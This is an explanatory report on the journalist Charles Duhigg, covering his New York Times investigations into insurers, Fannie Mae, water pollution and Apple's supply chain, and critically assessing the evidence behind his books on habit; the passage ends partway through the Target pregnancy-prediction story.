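# Charles Duhigg: from New York Times investigative reporter to writer for The New Yorker

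## Education, early jobs and first investigations

Charles Duhigg (born 1974) is an American journalist who writes about how companies work and how people behave inside them. He is best known for *The Power of Habit*, which spent more than three years on bestseller lists, and for a New York Times series on Apple that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013. Much of his newspaper work is explanatory reporting, which makes significant and complex subjects clear to general readers and has its own Pulitzer category.

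Duhigg came to journalism late, after starting a business. According to Jonathan Shaw's profile in Harvard Magazine, *Reporting, with an M.B.A*, he grew up in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and majored in intellectual history at Yale. After a year abroad, he and his father started a company, identified in Duhigg's own biography as SWPA Education Management Group, to develop education programs for medically underserved areas. He told Shaw that he had no idea what he was doing, so he went to Harvard Business School. He arrived in the fall of 2001, two weeks before the September 11 attacks, and the Enron accounting scandal broke a few weeks after them.

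By his own account, Duhigg became a journalist because of a dull summer job. In 2002, between his two years at Harvard, he built spreadsheets for a private-equity firm in New Mexico. At eleven each morning he let himself listen to one episode of the radio program *This American Life*, or at most two, because he didn't want to run out.

After earning his M.B.A. in 2003, Duhigg got an internship at The Washington Post that was in effect a tryout. About 23 of the roughly 30 interns got jobs, but he did not. He remembers being advised to go and learn at another paper because "you sound too much like the people that we cover." He still thinks the Post wasn't exactly right, though he understands the decision. He told Shaw that business students learn two things nobody advertises: how to use terms like "internal rates of return" and "portfolio theory" with ease, and how to show people in a room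 that they belong to the same club. Because no contract can foresee every problem, people in business have to trust one another, and they learn a kind of optimism about insiders, while newspaper editors want reporters to have the opposite attitude.

Duhigg worked at the Los Angeles Times from 2003 to 2006. He covered the music business, and less than a year out of business school he pushed for and got an assignment in Iraq. He shared a house in Baghdad with three other reporters, wrote up bombings and the daily press conferences, and went on patrol with American troops from their forward bases. He was interested in the danger and in the army as an organization that runs on rehearsed routines. A conversation with an officer in Iraq about riots gave him the initial idea for his first book. His first editor at the paper taught him that at some point in the reporting "you'll feel that you have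 the moral authority" to write about a subject.

The New York Times hired Duhigg in 2006. He had told the editor who interviewed him that if he could write about anything, it would be insurance, and he explained why in a memo that took him two weeks. He stayed for 11 years, as a reporter, an editor and finally a columnist, then left to write for magazines.

### Golden Opportunities

The insurance idea became part of "Golden Opportunities", a series on businesses that profit at old people's expense. It is also the clearest example of Duhigg using his business training. He would ask himself, "If I were going to run a scam, how would I do it?"

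Long-term care insurance pays for a nursing home, an assisted-living home or help at home. Customers pay premiums for years before making a claim, and by then they are old and probably ill. A dishonest insurer can therefore avoid paying without refusing anyone outright. It can sell policies to seniors, delay claims by muddling the paperwork, and hope that the customers die or develop Alzheimer's disease before they file. Once Duhigg had worked out this scheme on paper, he found it easier to locate companies that behaved that way. Lawyers who had sued them pointed him to depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial. He told Shaw that the work was time-consuming but not hard.

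Duhigg's article "Aged, Frail and Denied Care by Their Insurers" ran on the front page of The New York Times on March 26, 2007. A Senate press release, *Grassley seeks information from long-term care insurance providers* (2007), reproduces the full text. Duhigg drew on more than 400 of the thousands of grievances and lawsuits that policyholders had filed in recent years. He also used interviews with 10 former employees of one large insurer, Conseco, and depositions of more than a dozen others. The Times obtained those depositions, which the parties had sealed when they settled the lawsuits.

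The testimony closely matches the imagined scam. A claims adjuster for Conseco and its affiliate Bankers Life swore that she denied claims over missing records while her employer forbade her to phone the nursing homes or doctors who had them. If a customer didn't mail documents within 21 days, Conseco might abandon the claim, sometimes without telling the customer. A senior manager testified that the company sometimes withheld payment until it received documents the policy did not require.

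Duhigg told the story through Mary Rose Derks, a Montana widow who had bought her policy in 1990 for about $100 a month and entered an assisted-living home in 2002. Conseco sent her family more than a dozen letters. In one, it denied the claim because the home lacked a registered nurse on duty around the clock, though her policy contained no such requirement. The family had paid about $70,000 by the time the article ran. Conseco denied the family's allegations in court and declined to discuss the case.

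The risk of imagining a fraud and then looking for companies that match it is that a reporter will probably find some. Complaints alone can't show how common the practice is, because satisfied customers don't file them. The article's best safeguard is a comparison of complaint rates, based on data from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. In 2005 Conseco drew more than one complaint for every 383 long-term-care policyholders, compared with one for every 1,207 at Penn Treaty, a smaller specialist, and one for every 12,434 at Genworth, the largest company in the market. The complaints also covered prices and advertising, but the routine dissatisfaction that any insurer faces can't easily explain why Conseco's rate was more than 30 times Genworth's.

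Penn Treaty objected that complaints were a flawed measure and said it denied fewer than 1.7 percent of claims each year on eligibility grounds. But that figure leaves out the tactics at issue, which were delays and denials over paperwork.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, responded within days. On April 3 he asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to examine the industry, and he cited Duhigg's article in a footnote. In June his spokeswoman quoted him as having put insurers "on notice" and attached the article for other reporters (Kozeny, 2007, *GAO report on long-term care insurance*). The GAO report in that title concerned a separate question, which Grassley had raised with two colleagues. In September he wrote to 11 insurers with detailed questions about how they handled claims.

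By then he had figures from the regulators showing that complaints about long-term care insurance had risen 92 percent from 2001 to 2006, and that more than 70 percent of appealed denials ended in the policyholder's favor. Grassley conceded that growing sales might explain the rise in complaints, but they don't explain the appeal results, which the regulators called unusual for health-related insurance.

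Penn Treaty's later history supports a less noticed part of Duhigg's article, which reported that the company and its rivals won customers in the 1990s with very low prices, then found that they had underestimated how long people would live in nursing homes. *Pa. braces for largest health insurance failure in U.S. history* (2016), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a fight over the company that centered on those old prices. A judge had written in 2012 that Penn Treaty could pay claims for years if the state let it raise its rates enough. Regulators resisted, arguing that nobody would trust an insurer that lured buyers with a low rate and raised it steeply once they were old. Customers of such a company risked both delayed claims and premiums that could never have covered the promised benefits.

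Duhigg won prizes for the series. Long Island University's *Past George Polk Award Winners* lists him alone for the 2007 award in medical reporting, with a citation that covers nursing homes and investors as well as insurers. The Hillman Foundation's *The Hillman Prize Previous Honorees* also lists him alone as the 2008 newspaper winner for "Golden Opportunities".

### The Reckoning

"The Reckoning" was a team project in which the editors sought to explain the causes of the 2008 financial crisis while it was still going on. The digital edition, The New York Times' *The Reckoning* (2008), collects 19 articles from September 28 to December 28 of that year. Gretchen Morgenson wrote the first, on how a London unit of 377 people nearly brought down the insurer A.I.G. Duhigg had the sole byline on the fourth, about Fannie Mae, published on October 5.

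Fannie Mae was a government-sponsored company that bought home loans from lenders. It kept some and resold most to investors, and for a fee it promised to pay if the borrower defaulted. Duhigg called it "essentially a mortgage insurance company" in *Pressured to Take More Risk, Fannie Hit a Tipping Point*, and his insurance memo had made the subject familiar to him. The business works as long as the fee matches the risk. Fannie used computer models to rank borrowers and set higher fees for riskier loans, which in theory would cover the losses.

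Duhigg asked why a company with such models had taken on so many loans that went bad. He attributed this to pressure from several sides on Daniel Mudd, who became chief executive in 2004. Wall Street firms had begun to buy loans directly from lenders, and in the previous year Fannie had lost 56 percent of its loan-reselling business to them and other competitors. Angelo Mozilo, head of the big lender Countrywide, told Mudd that Fannie was becoming irrelevant and would lose more unless it took Countrywide's riskier loans. Shareholders wanted higher profits. Regulators raised the company's targets for affordable housing, and Democrats in Congress demanded more loans to poorer buyers.

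Fannie bought many of the new loans, such as those that required no paperwork from the borrower, even though they were too novel for the models to analyze fully. A former senior executive told Duhigg that when the models did produce a result, it showed that Fannie was charging far too little. Fannie's purchases and guarantees of risky loans still came to at least $270 billion from 2005 to 2008, over three times the total for its whole previous history.

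That number comes from company filings and industry data. A reader has to be more careful with the scenes, which Duhigg drew from dozens of interviews, mostly with people who asked for anonymity to avoid legal trouble. Two people said that Mudd had told employees to "get aggressive on risk-taking, or get out of the company." Mudd did not recall saying this. Another witness said that when Mudd's chief risk officer urged caution, Mudd asked whom he was supposed to fight with first. Mudd denied it. Duhigg printed Mudd's responses next to the quotations, which is fair, but the reader still cannot tell whose account is right.

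The broad explanation has since had some support, though not from an independent witness. In an interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress had set up to study the causes of the crash, Mudd described the move into unconventional loans as part of a continuing comparison with a market that was doing far more of them. He had told Duhigg much the same thing in 2008. Duhigg and Mudd agree that the market influenced the move, but they differ on whether Mudd ignored warnings, a question in which Mudd has a personal stake.

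No official response to the article stands out, because the government had seized Fannie and its sister company Freddie Mac the month before, pledging up to $200 billion in public money to support them. The companies had also disclosed investigations by federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission on September 26.

"The Reckoning" was honored as a group effort. When it became a finalist for the Gerald Loeb Award, a leading prize in business journalism, the trade site Talking Biz News (2009) listed nine reporters, including Duhigg. The series won in the category for large newspapers, the site reported in *NYT, WSJ, Bloomberg News, Charlotte Observer among Loeb winners* (2009). The Times was also a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize in Public Service for its coverage of the meltdown as a whole. The citation, on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page (2009), doesn't mention the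 series or any reporter. It praises the paper for making finance "accessible to an often bewildered public", which is close to a definition of explanatory reporting. The two categories overlap, and that year's Pulitzer finalists in Explanatory Reporting included two reporters who had explained the near-collapse of A.I.G., the subject of Morgenson's article.

### Toxic Waters

For "Toxic Waters", which began in September 2009, Duhigg turned from finance to pollution and used data instead of testimony. The Clean Water Act, which Congress had passed almost four decades earlier, requires polluters to disclose what they dump into waterways and lets regulators fine or jail offenders. Duhigg wanted to know whether regulators were using those powers.

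Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE, 2025) credits Duhigg with more than 500 requests under freedom-of-information laws. The requests went to every state and to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (E.P.A.), and they brought in hundreds of thousands of pollution records. The Times used these to build a national database of violations, more complete than any the states or the agency kept, and put a version online where readers could look up their own community. The newspaper described its method in a blog post, *Toxic water* (2009).

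Polluters had broken the Clean Water Act more than 500,000 times, and few had paid a fine, according to the lead article, which CorpWatch republished as *US: Clean Water Laws Are Neglected, at a Cost in Suffering*. Duhigg opened with a family near Charleston, West Virginia, whose tap water contained lead, nickel and other heavy metals. One son had scabs from the bathwater, and another had caps on many of his teeth where the enamel had worn away. Some companies in the area had told the state, as the law required, that they were pumping illegal concentrations of chemicals into the ground, and the same chemicals came out of residents' taps. Regulators never punished the companies, according to the text published in The Bend Bulletin as *Clean water laws ignored, at a cost* (2009).

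This is strong evidence about enforcement, because the polluters had reported their own violations and the state could hardly claim not to know. It is weaker evidence about illness. Finding the same chemicals in the ground and in tap water makes them a plausible cause, but it doesn't establish what damaged a particular child's teeth, and the total number of violations doesn't show how many people fell ill.

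The figures on exposure also measure different things. The Times estimated that one in 10 Americans (about 30 million people) had been exposed to drinking water that contained dangerous chemicals or fell short of a federal health benchmark in some other way. When Duhigg appeared on the news program Democracy Now! that week, the introduction gave a narrower figure: 40 percent of community water systems had violated a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, at least once, exposing more than 23 million people to potential danger. The Times estimate includes water that may have been unhealthy without breaking that law.

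The same broadcast mentioned an E.P.A. freeze on permits for 79 mountaintop mining sites in four states, pending a review under the Clean Water Act. The agency had announced the freeze two days before the first article in the series appeared, so the series' publication did not prompt it.

Duhigg led the investigation and wrote the lead article. IRE's entry names no other reporter. His biography lists an IRE Medal and a Scripps Howard National Journalism Award. It doesn't link either award to a particular series, but he won both for work published in 2009, the year of "Toxic Waters".

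## The iEconomy series on Apple and the 2013 Pulitzer Prize

"The iEconomy" was a 2012 New York Times series that examined the global economy through Apple and other technology companies. In its nomination letter, posted on the Pulitzer Prizes' website, the paper said the series grew out of the question of why America doesn't make any cellphones. Reporters in six nations worked on it, led by Duhigg in the United States and by Keith Bradsher and David Barboza in China.

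Duhigg's earlier series had relied on depositions and pollution records, but far fewer such documents were available on Apple. The company refused interviews, and its employees knew they could lose their jobs for talking to a reporter without permission. So the team built a database of hundreds of current and former Apple executives and contacted each one. Duhigg told Harvard Magazine that he approached some 900 people to find the 20 or 30 former employees who would talk to him. The nomination letter cites more than six dozen insiders, a figure that covers the whole team.

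By Duhigg's count, about 3 percent of the people he tried to interview agreed to speak, and many of the team's sources asked for anonymity. People who agree may well be unhappier with a company than those who refuse. The series is more reliable where Apple's own published reports and filings support what the insiders said.

There were nine parts, and Duhigg's byline is on six of them.

### Why the iPhone left

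Duhigg and Bradsher wrote the first part, published on January 21, 2012. It opens with a dinner at which President Obama asked Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, what it would take to make iPhones in the United States. Jobs replied that those jobs weren't coming back. At the time, Apple employed 43,000 people in the country and 20,000 abroad. Its contractors employed another 700,000, almost all of them overseas.

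Duhigg and Bradsher argued that cheap labor was a minor reason Apple built its products abroad. Academics and analysts estimated that American wages would add as much as $65 to the cost of an iPhone, on which Apple often made hundreds of dollars in profit. An engineer at Apple's old plant in Elk Grove, California, had seen the same pattern in the 1990s, when a $1,500 computer cost $22 to build there, excluding materials, and $4.85 in Taiwan. The difference came mostly from inventory costs and the time each task took.

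Apple went to China for speed, scale and suppliers close together. Little more than a month before the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, Jobs found scratches on the plastic screen of his prototype and demanded glass within six weeks. The American company Corning could make strengthened glass, but someone had to cut it into millions of screens. A Chinese factory bidding for the job had already begun to build a new wing in case it won. Thanks to government subsidies, it could offer free samples and engineers at almost no cost. Apple also needed about 8,700 industrial engineers to oversee assembly. Its analysts thought finding them might take nine months in the United States, but it took 15 days in China.

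The best-known scene in the article has weaker support. One unnamed former Apple executive said that when the new screens reached the assembly plant near midnight, a foreman woke 8,000 workers in their dormitories, gave each a biscuit and a cup of tea, and had them fitting glass within half an hour. Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that ran the plant, said such a shift was impossible because its timecard system barred unscheduled work and employees got 12 hours' notice of changes. Foxconn employees challenged that in interviews. Something like the scene probably happened, but the numbers come only from the executive's memory.

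A larger problem is that much of the evidence that Apple had no choice came from its own executives, who had reason to describe a choice as a necessity. An economist praised the article in the Economic Policy Institute's *Apple execs (like everyone else) overlook global exchange rates* but thought it had missed the overvalued dollar, which China had helped sustain by intervening in currency markets. If the economist was right, some of the American disadvantage came from a government policy that could change.

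### Inside the factories

The second part, by Duhigg and Barboza, appeared on January 25 and centered on Lai Xiaodong, a 22-year-old college graduate who repaired machines at Foxconn's iPad factory in Chengdu. He earned about $22 a day, and his paychecks showed that he worked 12 hours a day, six days a week. Machines polishing iPad cases filled his workshop with aluminum dust. In May 2011 the dust exploded, killing Lai and three others and injuring 18.

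Two weeks before the blast, a Hong Kong advocacy group, Students and Scholars Against Corporate Misbehavior (SACOM), published a warning about dust and poor ventilation at the plant. It sent Apple a copy and got no response. Seven months after the blast, aluminum dust exploded at another iPad factory, in Shanghai, and injured 59 people. Apple said the causes were different but gave no details.

Duhigg and Barboza argued more broadly that the way Apple bought parts undercut its own code of conduct for suppliers. Apple asked a supplier what every part cost, how many workers it needed and what it paid them, then set a price that left a thin profit. One supplier's executive said that Apple would come back the next year for a 10 percent price cut. The supplier could save money by making people work faster or longer, or by using cheaper chemicals. Another Apple supplier, Wintek, made workers clean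 iPhone screens with n-hexane because it dried almost three times as fast as rubbing alcohol. The chemical, which can damage nerves, injured 137 workers.

As in "Toxic Waters", the best evidence was self-reported. In 2011 Apple audited 229 facilities and found that at least half the workers at 93 of them exceeded its limit of 60 hours a week. Former executives said the company had dropped fewer than 15 suppliers for violations since 2007.

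Some of the witnesses are easier to doubt. Li Mingqi, a former Foxconn manager who said that Apple had never cared about anything except quality and cost, was suing Foxconn over his dismissal. A consultant at Business for Social Responsibility, which had advised Apple, said that lives could have been saved if Apple had pressed Foxconn to accept a worker hotline before a run of suicides. The organization's president rejected that account. Duhigg and Barboza disclosed the lawsuit and printed the president's reply. They did not show that price pressure caused the Chengdu explosion. The case against Apple over the explosion rests on the unanswered warning about a danger that ventilation can control.

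### Taxes, stores, cars, robots, patents and apps

On April 29, Duhigg and David Kocieniewski, who also won a Pulitzer for a series on tax avoidance, explained how Apple legally lowered its taxes. Apple moved royalties on patents developed in California to a subsidiary in Ireland, which taxed some of the profits at about 12.5 percent instead of the American rate of 35 percent. A second Irish subsidiary let other profits flow to tax-free companies in the Caribbean, and treaties allowed some profits to pass through the Netherlands almost untaxed. Accountants call this arrangement the "Double Irish With a Dutch Sandwich."

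Apple paid $3.3 billion in cash taxes on $34.2 billion of profit in its last fiscal year, a rate of 9.8 percent, while Wal-Mart paid 24 percent. The comparison is rough, since cash taxes can include payments for other years. Apple reported a tax rate of nearly 25 percent, but that included taxes it might never pay.

David Segal wrote the fourth part, which was about Apple's stores and was published on June 24. About 30,000 of Apple's 43,000 American employees worked in the stores, many for around $25,000 a year, and average revenue per store employee was $473,000.

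The fifth part of the series, published on August 4, tested the claim that iPhone work could not return. Bill Vlasic, Hiroko Tabuchi and Duhigg looked back at Nissan, whose executives had doubted in 1979 that Americans could build cars to Japanese standards. Under pressure from import limits, Nissan opened a plant in Tennessee in 1983, and its Japanese suppliers set up nearby. By 2012 it employed 15,000 people in the United States. Brazil had meanwhile used tax breaks and tariffs to get Foxconn to assemble iPhones and iPads near São Paulo.

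The nomination letter likens Apple's arguments to the carmakers' old ones, which it calls "baseless." That comparison goes too far for phones. The Brazilian plant had only 1,000 workers, and the latest iPad cost about $760 in Brazil, compared with $499 in the United States. Brazil showed that a government can use financial incentives to attract final assembly. The first article's point about the engineers and parts makers around the assembly line is harder to dismiss, since Nissan needed years and considerable political pressure to build up an equivalent network in Tennessee.

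In his August 19 article, John Markoff suggested that factories might come back without most of the jobs. At a Philips shaver plant in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms did work that hundreds of people did by hand at a sister plant in China. The Dutch plant had about a tenth as many workers per shift.

Duhigg and Steve Lohr wrote about software patents on October 7. They followed Apple's application for a voice- and text-based search tool, which examiners rejected nine times before approving a slightly reworded version on the tenth attempt. Apple then used the patent to sue Samsung. The eighth part, by David Streitfeld on November 17, was about app developers. He followed a Maryland couple who gave up more than $200,000 in income and savings to write apps, which had earned them $4,964 that year.

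Bradsher and Duhigg returned to the factories for the last part of the series, published on December 27. A worker in Chengdu had received a chair with a proper back to replace one whose back was too small to lean against. Apple had tripled its social responsibility staff and started talking to advocates it had once rebuffed. But illegal overtime continued, and two advocacy groups had found students working at a Foxconn plant against their will.

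### The prize

The series won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting. The award went to the staff of The New York Times, so Duhigg shared it. He describes himself as the team's leader, though the nomination letter also names Bradsher and Barboza as leaders. The Pulitzer Prizes' photograph shows all three receiving the award. The citation praised the series for illustrating "the darker side of a changing global economy". Barboza won a second Pulitzer that year for his work on the hidden wealth of Chinese leaders' families.

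The letter to the board also stated that there had been no factual corrections. The Times did print one correction to the first article, but it concerned a production error that had dropped a passage about the engineers from one edition.

### Who raised the wages?

The letter lists several reforms as "a direct result" of the series, starting with 25 percent raises for more than a million workers at the factories. Duhigg later went further, telling Harvard Magazine that Foxconn gave every employee a raise, that other manufacturers had to follow, and that "someone figured out" that about three million people had gained.

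Foxconn announced raises of 16 to 25 percent on February 18, 2012, less than four weeks after the second article. Pay rose to between 1,800 and 2,500 yuan a month ($285 to $400), according to AP's *Taiwan's Foxconn raises wages for Chinese workers* (2012). Wages had been rising quickly since well before the Times began the series. The February raise was Foxconn's third since 2010, Taipei Times (2012) reported, and UPI (2012) put junior workers' pay at double its level of three years earlier.

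A writer at China Labour Bulletin, a labor-rights group, suspected that Foxconn was instead trying to keep its pay slightly above the legal minimum. Shenzhen increased its minimum wage by about 13 percent on February 1, the day Foxconn's raise took effect. That increase would account for most of a 16 percent raise and about half of a 25 percent one. It applied directly only to Shenzhen, but the writer expected competition for workers to push up pay in other cities.

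Foxconn denied that the auditors Apple had invited in influenced the raise. Its spokesman said in DW's *Foxconn altruism* (2012) that the company had decided on it before they arrived on February 13. The articles could still have influenced the decision, since they were already out by then. Foxconn also backdated the raise to February 1, so the effective date is weak evidence of when it made the decision. Most likely, some raise was coming anyway, and bad publicity may have made it larger or quicker.

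The figure of three million is harder to accept. Counts that year put Foxconn's workforce in China at between 1 million and 1.4 million, so more than half of the three million must have worked for other companies. A Hewlett-Packard executive told Bradsher and Duhigg that when the largest employer raises wages, every other factory has to match it, but China Labour Bulletin doubted that smaller manufacturers could afford to. Duhigg didn't say who had calculated the figure, so it is only anecdotal.

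There is a stronger case that the series influenced the inspections, although the dates complicate this claim too. Apple joined the Fair Labor Association, a workplace monitoring group, on January 13, according to The Next Web, eight days before the first article. It published its first list of suppliers the same month. Michigan Public (2012) noted that these steps came soon after *This American Life* broadcast an hour on Apple's Chinese suppliers. However, the Times had been sending Apple and Foxconn detailed questions since 2011, so its reporting could have had an effect before publication. The Economic Policy Institute's *Fair Labor Association report leaves big questions about change at Apple/Foxconn* credits the newspaper, without qualification, with forcing the audit.

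The audit supported the second article's account of working hours, which Foxconn had disputed. The Fair Labor Association surveyed workers from February 13 to March 3 at three plants with 288,800 people on Apple lines, according to its *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report*. Many worked more than 60 hours a week, when the legal maximum was 49. According to a press report reposted as MCLC's *Foxconn breaking employment laws*, more than a third had gone without their statutory weekly day off between November and January. But Svensson (2012), in *Illegal overtime on Apple assembly line*, also reported that many workers wanted more overtime because they needed the money.

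Foxconn promised to reach the legal limit by July 2013 without cutting anyone's total pay. Analysts told the Times that this would amount to a 50 percent raise for many workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Polishing Apple* cites SACOM's findings that take-home pay had fallen by May 2012 as overtime shrank, and that by September some iPhone workers were doing 100 hours of overtime a month, against a legal limit of 36. Apple and Foxconn had also promised back pay for unpaid overtime, but the association later confirmed that workers would not receive any. The institute accepted that hours had fallen somewhat, but its evidence, like that in the Times's own December article, is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that conditions had "significantly improved".

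The letter also exaggerates the series' effect on Apple's stores. It credits the series with raises for some 30,000 employees, roughly the entire American store staff. Segal had reported only that, four months after the Times began asking about pay, Apple was telling some of them about raises and wouldn't discuss the reason.

### Apple's answer and the easy target

Apple received long summaries of the first two articles and declined to comment. After the second appeared, its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the suggestion that Apple didn't care about its suppliers' workers "patently false and offensive". Philip Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *‘The New York Times’ Gets Its Pulitzer for Picking on Apple*, quotes the remark with approval. Cook had a point about Li's quotation, the harshest in the article, but his complaint doesn't answer the former executives whom Duhigg and Barboza also quoted. They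 said Apple's commitment to its code of conduct was sincere but gave way when the code threatened secrecy or a product launch.

Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote about Apple for Fortune, was the series' most persistent critic. He argued in *Can the N.Y. Times ride Apple all the way to a Pulitzer?* (2012) that Apple was "a big, fat, easy target" and that its competitors also outsourced work, avoided taxes and sued over patents, and paid even less attention to labor abuses.

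The reporters had conceded most of this in print. The second article names Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Sony and others whose products came from factories with bleak conditions, and the tax article says that almost every big corporation tries to pay less. They disagreed with Elmer-DeWitt about whether rivals were worse. Several suppliers told the Times that Hewlett-Packard allowed them slightly more profit if they spent it on working conditions. But Apple's annual reports were often the first to disclose abuses.

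Elmer-DeWitt had a stronger case about the final part, which he thought the Times had written to show the Pulitzer board that its reporting had brought reform. Bradsher and Duhigg reported real changes and were candid about the failures. In its nomination letter, the Times cited the same changes, left out most of the failures and credited the series.

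## The books on habit, productivity and conversation

An American army major in Kufa, a city 90 miles south of Baghdad, gave Duhigg the idea for his first book. The major had studied video of local riots and noticed a sequence, according to The Marginalian (2012). A crowd gathered in a plaza and grew over several hours. Spectators and food vendors turned up, then someone threw a rock or a bottle and violence began. The major asked the mayor to keep the food vendors out. The next time a riot seemed likely, Harvard Magazine reports, Iraqi police told American troops to stand by. Nobody was selling kebabs, and the crowd had dispersed by 8 p.m.

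The explanation is plausible, since hungry people do go home. But it is based on one evening without a riot, and the major had no similar plaza where kebabs were available to compare it with.

Duhigg built *The Power of Habit* (2012), *Smarter Faster Better* (2016) and *Supercommunicators* (2024) from stories because he thinks readers remember an idea through its story. He describes someone with a problem, turns to research that seems to explain what happened, and draws a rule the reader can use.

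The prologue to Duhigg's first book, *The Power of Habit*, combines a story, research and a rule in a few pages. *Extract* (2023), the passage his publisher released, describes how Lisa Allen decides to cross a desert in Egypt and gives up smoking to prepare. She takes up jogging in its place, loses 60 pounds, pays off her debts and runs a marathon. Researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health had spent three years studying her and more than two dozen others, scanning their brains and filming their daily routines. The rule is to start by changing one "keystone habit", which makes others easier to change.

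However, everyone in that study had already remade their life. To learn how often the rule works, the researchers would also have needed to include people who concentrated on one habit without success.

### The habit loop

In Duhigg's model, the habit loop, a cue sets off a routine, which brings a reward, and the reward teaches the brain to repeat the pattern. He explained the biology in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Habits* (2012), using the example of backing a car out of a driveway. A learner has to think about every step, which keeps the prefrontal cortex busy. With practice, the basal ganglia, a much older part of the brain, take over, and the driver can think about the day's first meeting.

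He often adds that more than 40 percent of what people do each day is habit. The figure comes from diary studies by the psychologist Wendy Wood and her colleagues, who asked people to record once an hour what they were doing and thinking. They counted as habits the things people did almost every day, usually in the same place. People's minds tended to wander during these actions, but the figure measures repetition, and someone who orders the same salad every day may still prefer it. The figure therefore can't support Duhigg's stronger statement, in *A Conversation with Charles Duhigg*, that the things we do each morning "weren't really choices at all."

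His advice for changing a habit, which he calls the Golden Rule, is to keep the cue and the reward and replace the routine. His usual example is his own habit of going to the cafeteria at The New York Times every afternoon to buy a chocolate-chip cookie, despite a reminder on his monitor not to. He noticed that the urge always came between about 3:15 and 3:45, so the cue was the time of day. To find the reward, he tried a candy bar one day, an apple the next and then a cup of water, and chatted with colleagues each time. The urge went away even with water, so he concluded that he had wanted the company. He began getting up from his desk at 3:30 to gossip with someone for 10 minutes, and told Fresh Air that he had lost 12 pounds.

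As wider evidence, Duhigg cites more than three dozen studies of former smokers, which found that people were more likely to quit if they identified their cues and rewards and found a substitute. The substitutes he suggests include push-ups, stretching and Nicorette. But Nicorette contains nicotine, so its success is little evidence that push-ups work. He also told Fresh Air that a vacation is a good time to stop smoking because the old cues and rewards are missing. That may be good advice, but it involves getting away from the old cues and rewards rather than keeping them.

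The Golden Rule also requires that people believe they can change. Duhigg's example is Alcoholics Anonymous, which gives drinkers a new routine and brings them together with others who have stayed sober. He said in 2012 that the program had no scientific basis, but the evidence has since improved. In a Cochrane review of 27 studies with 10,565 participants, John Kelly and colleagues (2020) found that structured programs steering drinkers into A.A. produced more continuous abstinence than other established treatments. They didn't establish that a replacement routine was the reason.

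### How long habits take, and how well they change

In January 2026 Duhigg told PBS that the cookie urge had taken about a week and a half to disappear (Nawaz and Buhre, 2026). New habits usually take much longer. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies in which 2,601 people tried to take up healthy behaviors such as flossing or eating better. Only four reported how long the habit took to form. Two gave medians of 59 and 66 days. In another, people who stretched every day needed 106 days on average if they did it in the morning and 154 in the evening. Individuals took from 4 to 335 days.

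Even these figures may be optimistic. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23 percent of participants reached the threshold for a habit, and Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

The review doesn't directly contradict Duhigg, because it excluded attempts to stop a bad habit and measured how long a new behavior took to become automatic, whereas Duhigg was timing how long an urge took to go away. By his own account he set an alarm for 3:30, so gossiping wasn't automatic yet.

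Researchers know less about getting rid of old habits. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, a randomized trial from March 2026, sets out the theory that drinking water whenever you would have reached for a biscuit should alter the underlying habit, while staying out of the kitchen or throwing the biscuits away only keeps it from being triggered. Replacing the biscuit with water is close to Duhigg's rule, although water hardly offers the same reward. The only earlier study to compare such strategies found no difference between them, possibly because it was poorly controlled. In the new trial, the strategies helped people weaken a snacking habit sooner, which is encouraging about the first weeks but doesn't show whether the change lasts.

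Duhigg has also given conflicting accounts of how stubborn habits are. In an older interview on Penguin Random House's *Charles Duhigg* page, he said that habits "don't change without a fight," but in 2026 he called them "very, very delicate" once people examine them. The older view fits the laboratory evidence better. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026) found that people were slower to switch away from responses they had practiced more.

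The most serious criticism is that the habit loop covers too many kinds of behavior. The psychologist Timothy D. Wilson made it in his 2012 New York Times review. He found the book entertaining and serious, but thought that its single framework overlooked important differences in why people act mindlessly. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, explain one such difference. Neuroscientists generally treat an action as a habit if people keep doing it when they no longer value the result. But what most people call bad habits, such as overeating or scrolling through social media, are largely temptations, which they give in to because they expect to enjoy them.

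By that standard, buying cookies may not have been much of a habit for Duhigg. He wanted company, and he stopped buying cookies as soon as he could get it without them. This would also explain why he changed so quickly. His method for finding the reward seems well suited to temptations, but there is less reason to expect it to work on behavior that no longer depends on a reward.

### The Target story

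Almost half of *The Power of Habit* is about organizations and societies, and much of that is about companies that profit from customers' habits. Procter & Gamble's odor spray Febreze sold badly as a cure for bad smells, even to people with a dozen cats. Sales rose quickly after the company added perfume and people began spraying it when they finished cleaning. On his own page for the book, Duhigg instead credits "a slight shift in advertising", though both may have helped.

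The chapter on the retailer Target became far better known. The New York Times Magazine ran an adapted version, "How Companies Learn Your Secrets," in February 2012, the month the book came out.

Eric Siegel told Duhigg about Target's project to predict which customers were pregnant. Siegel runs a conference series on predictive analytics, the use of data to forecast what individual people will do. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, described the project at one of these conferences in October 2010, and nobody in the audience reacted. A few months later, Duhigg asked Siegel for interesting discoveries, and Siegel mentioned the talk and introduced him to Pole. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reprints the book excerpt in which Siegel gives this account. Duhigg told Harvard Magazine that he tried two or three other leads first and took weeks to realize what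 he had found.

Target wanted to know about pregnancies because shoppers rarely change where they buy soap or toothpaste, but a baby upsets their routines. The store that reached the parents first had an advantage. Target assigned a Guest ID number to every shopper it could identify. It used the number to link the shopper's purchases, the coupons they used and the emails they opened with information it bought about income, marriage and housing.

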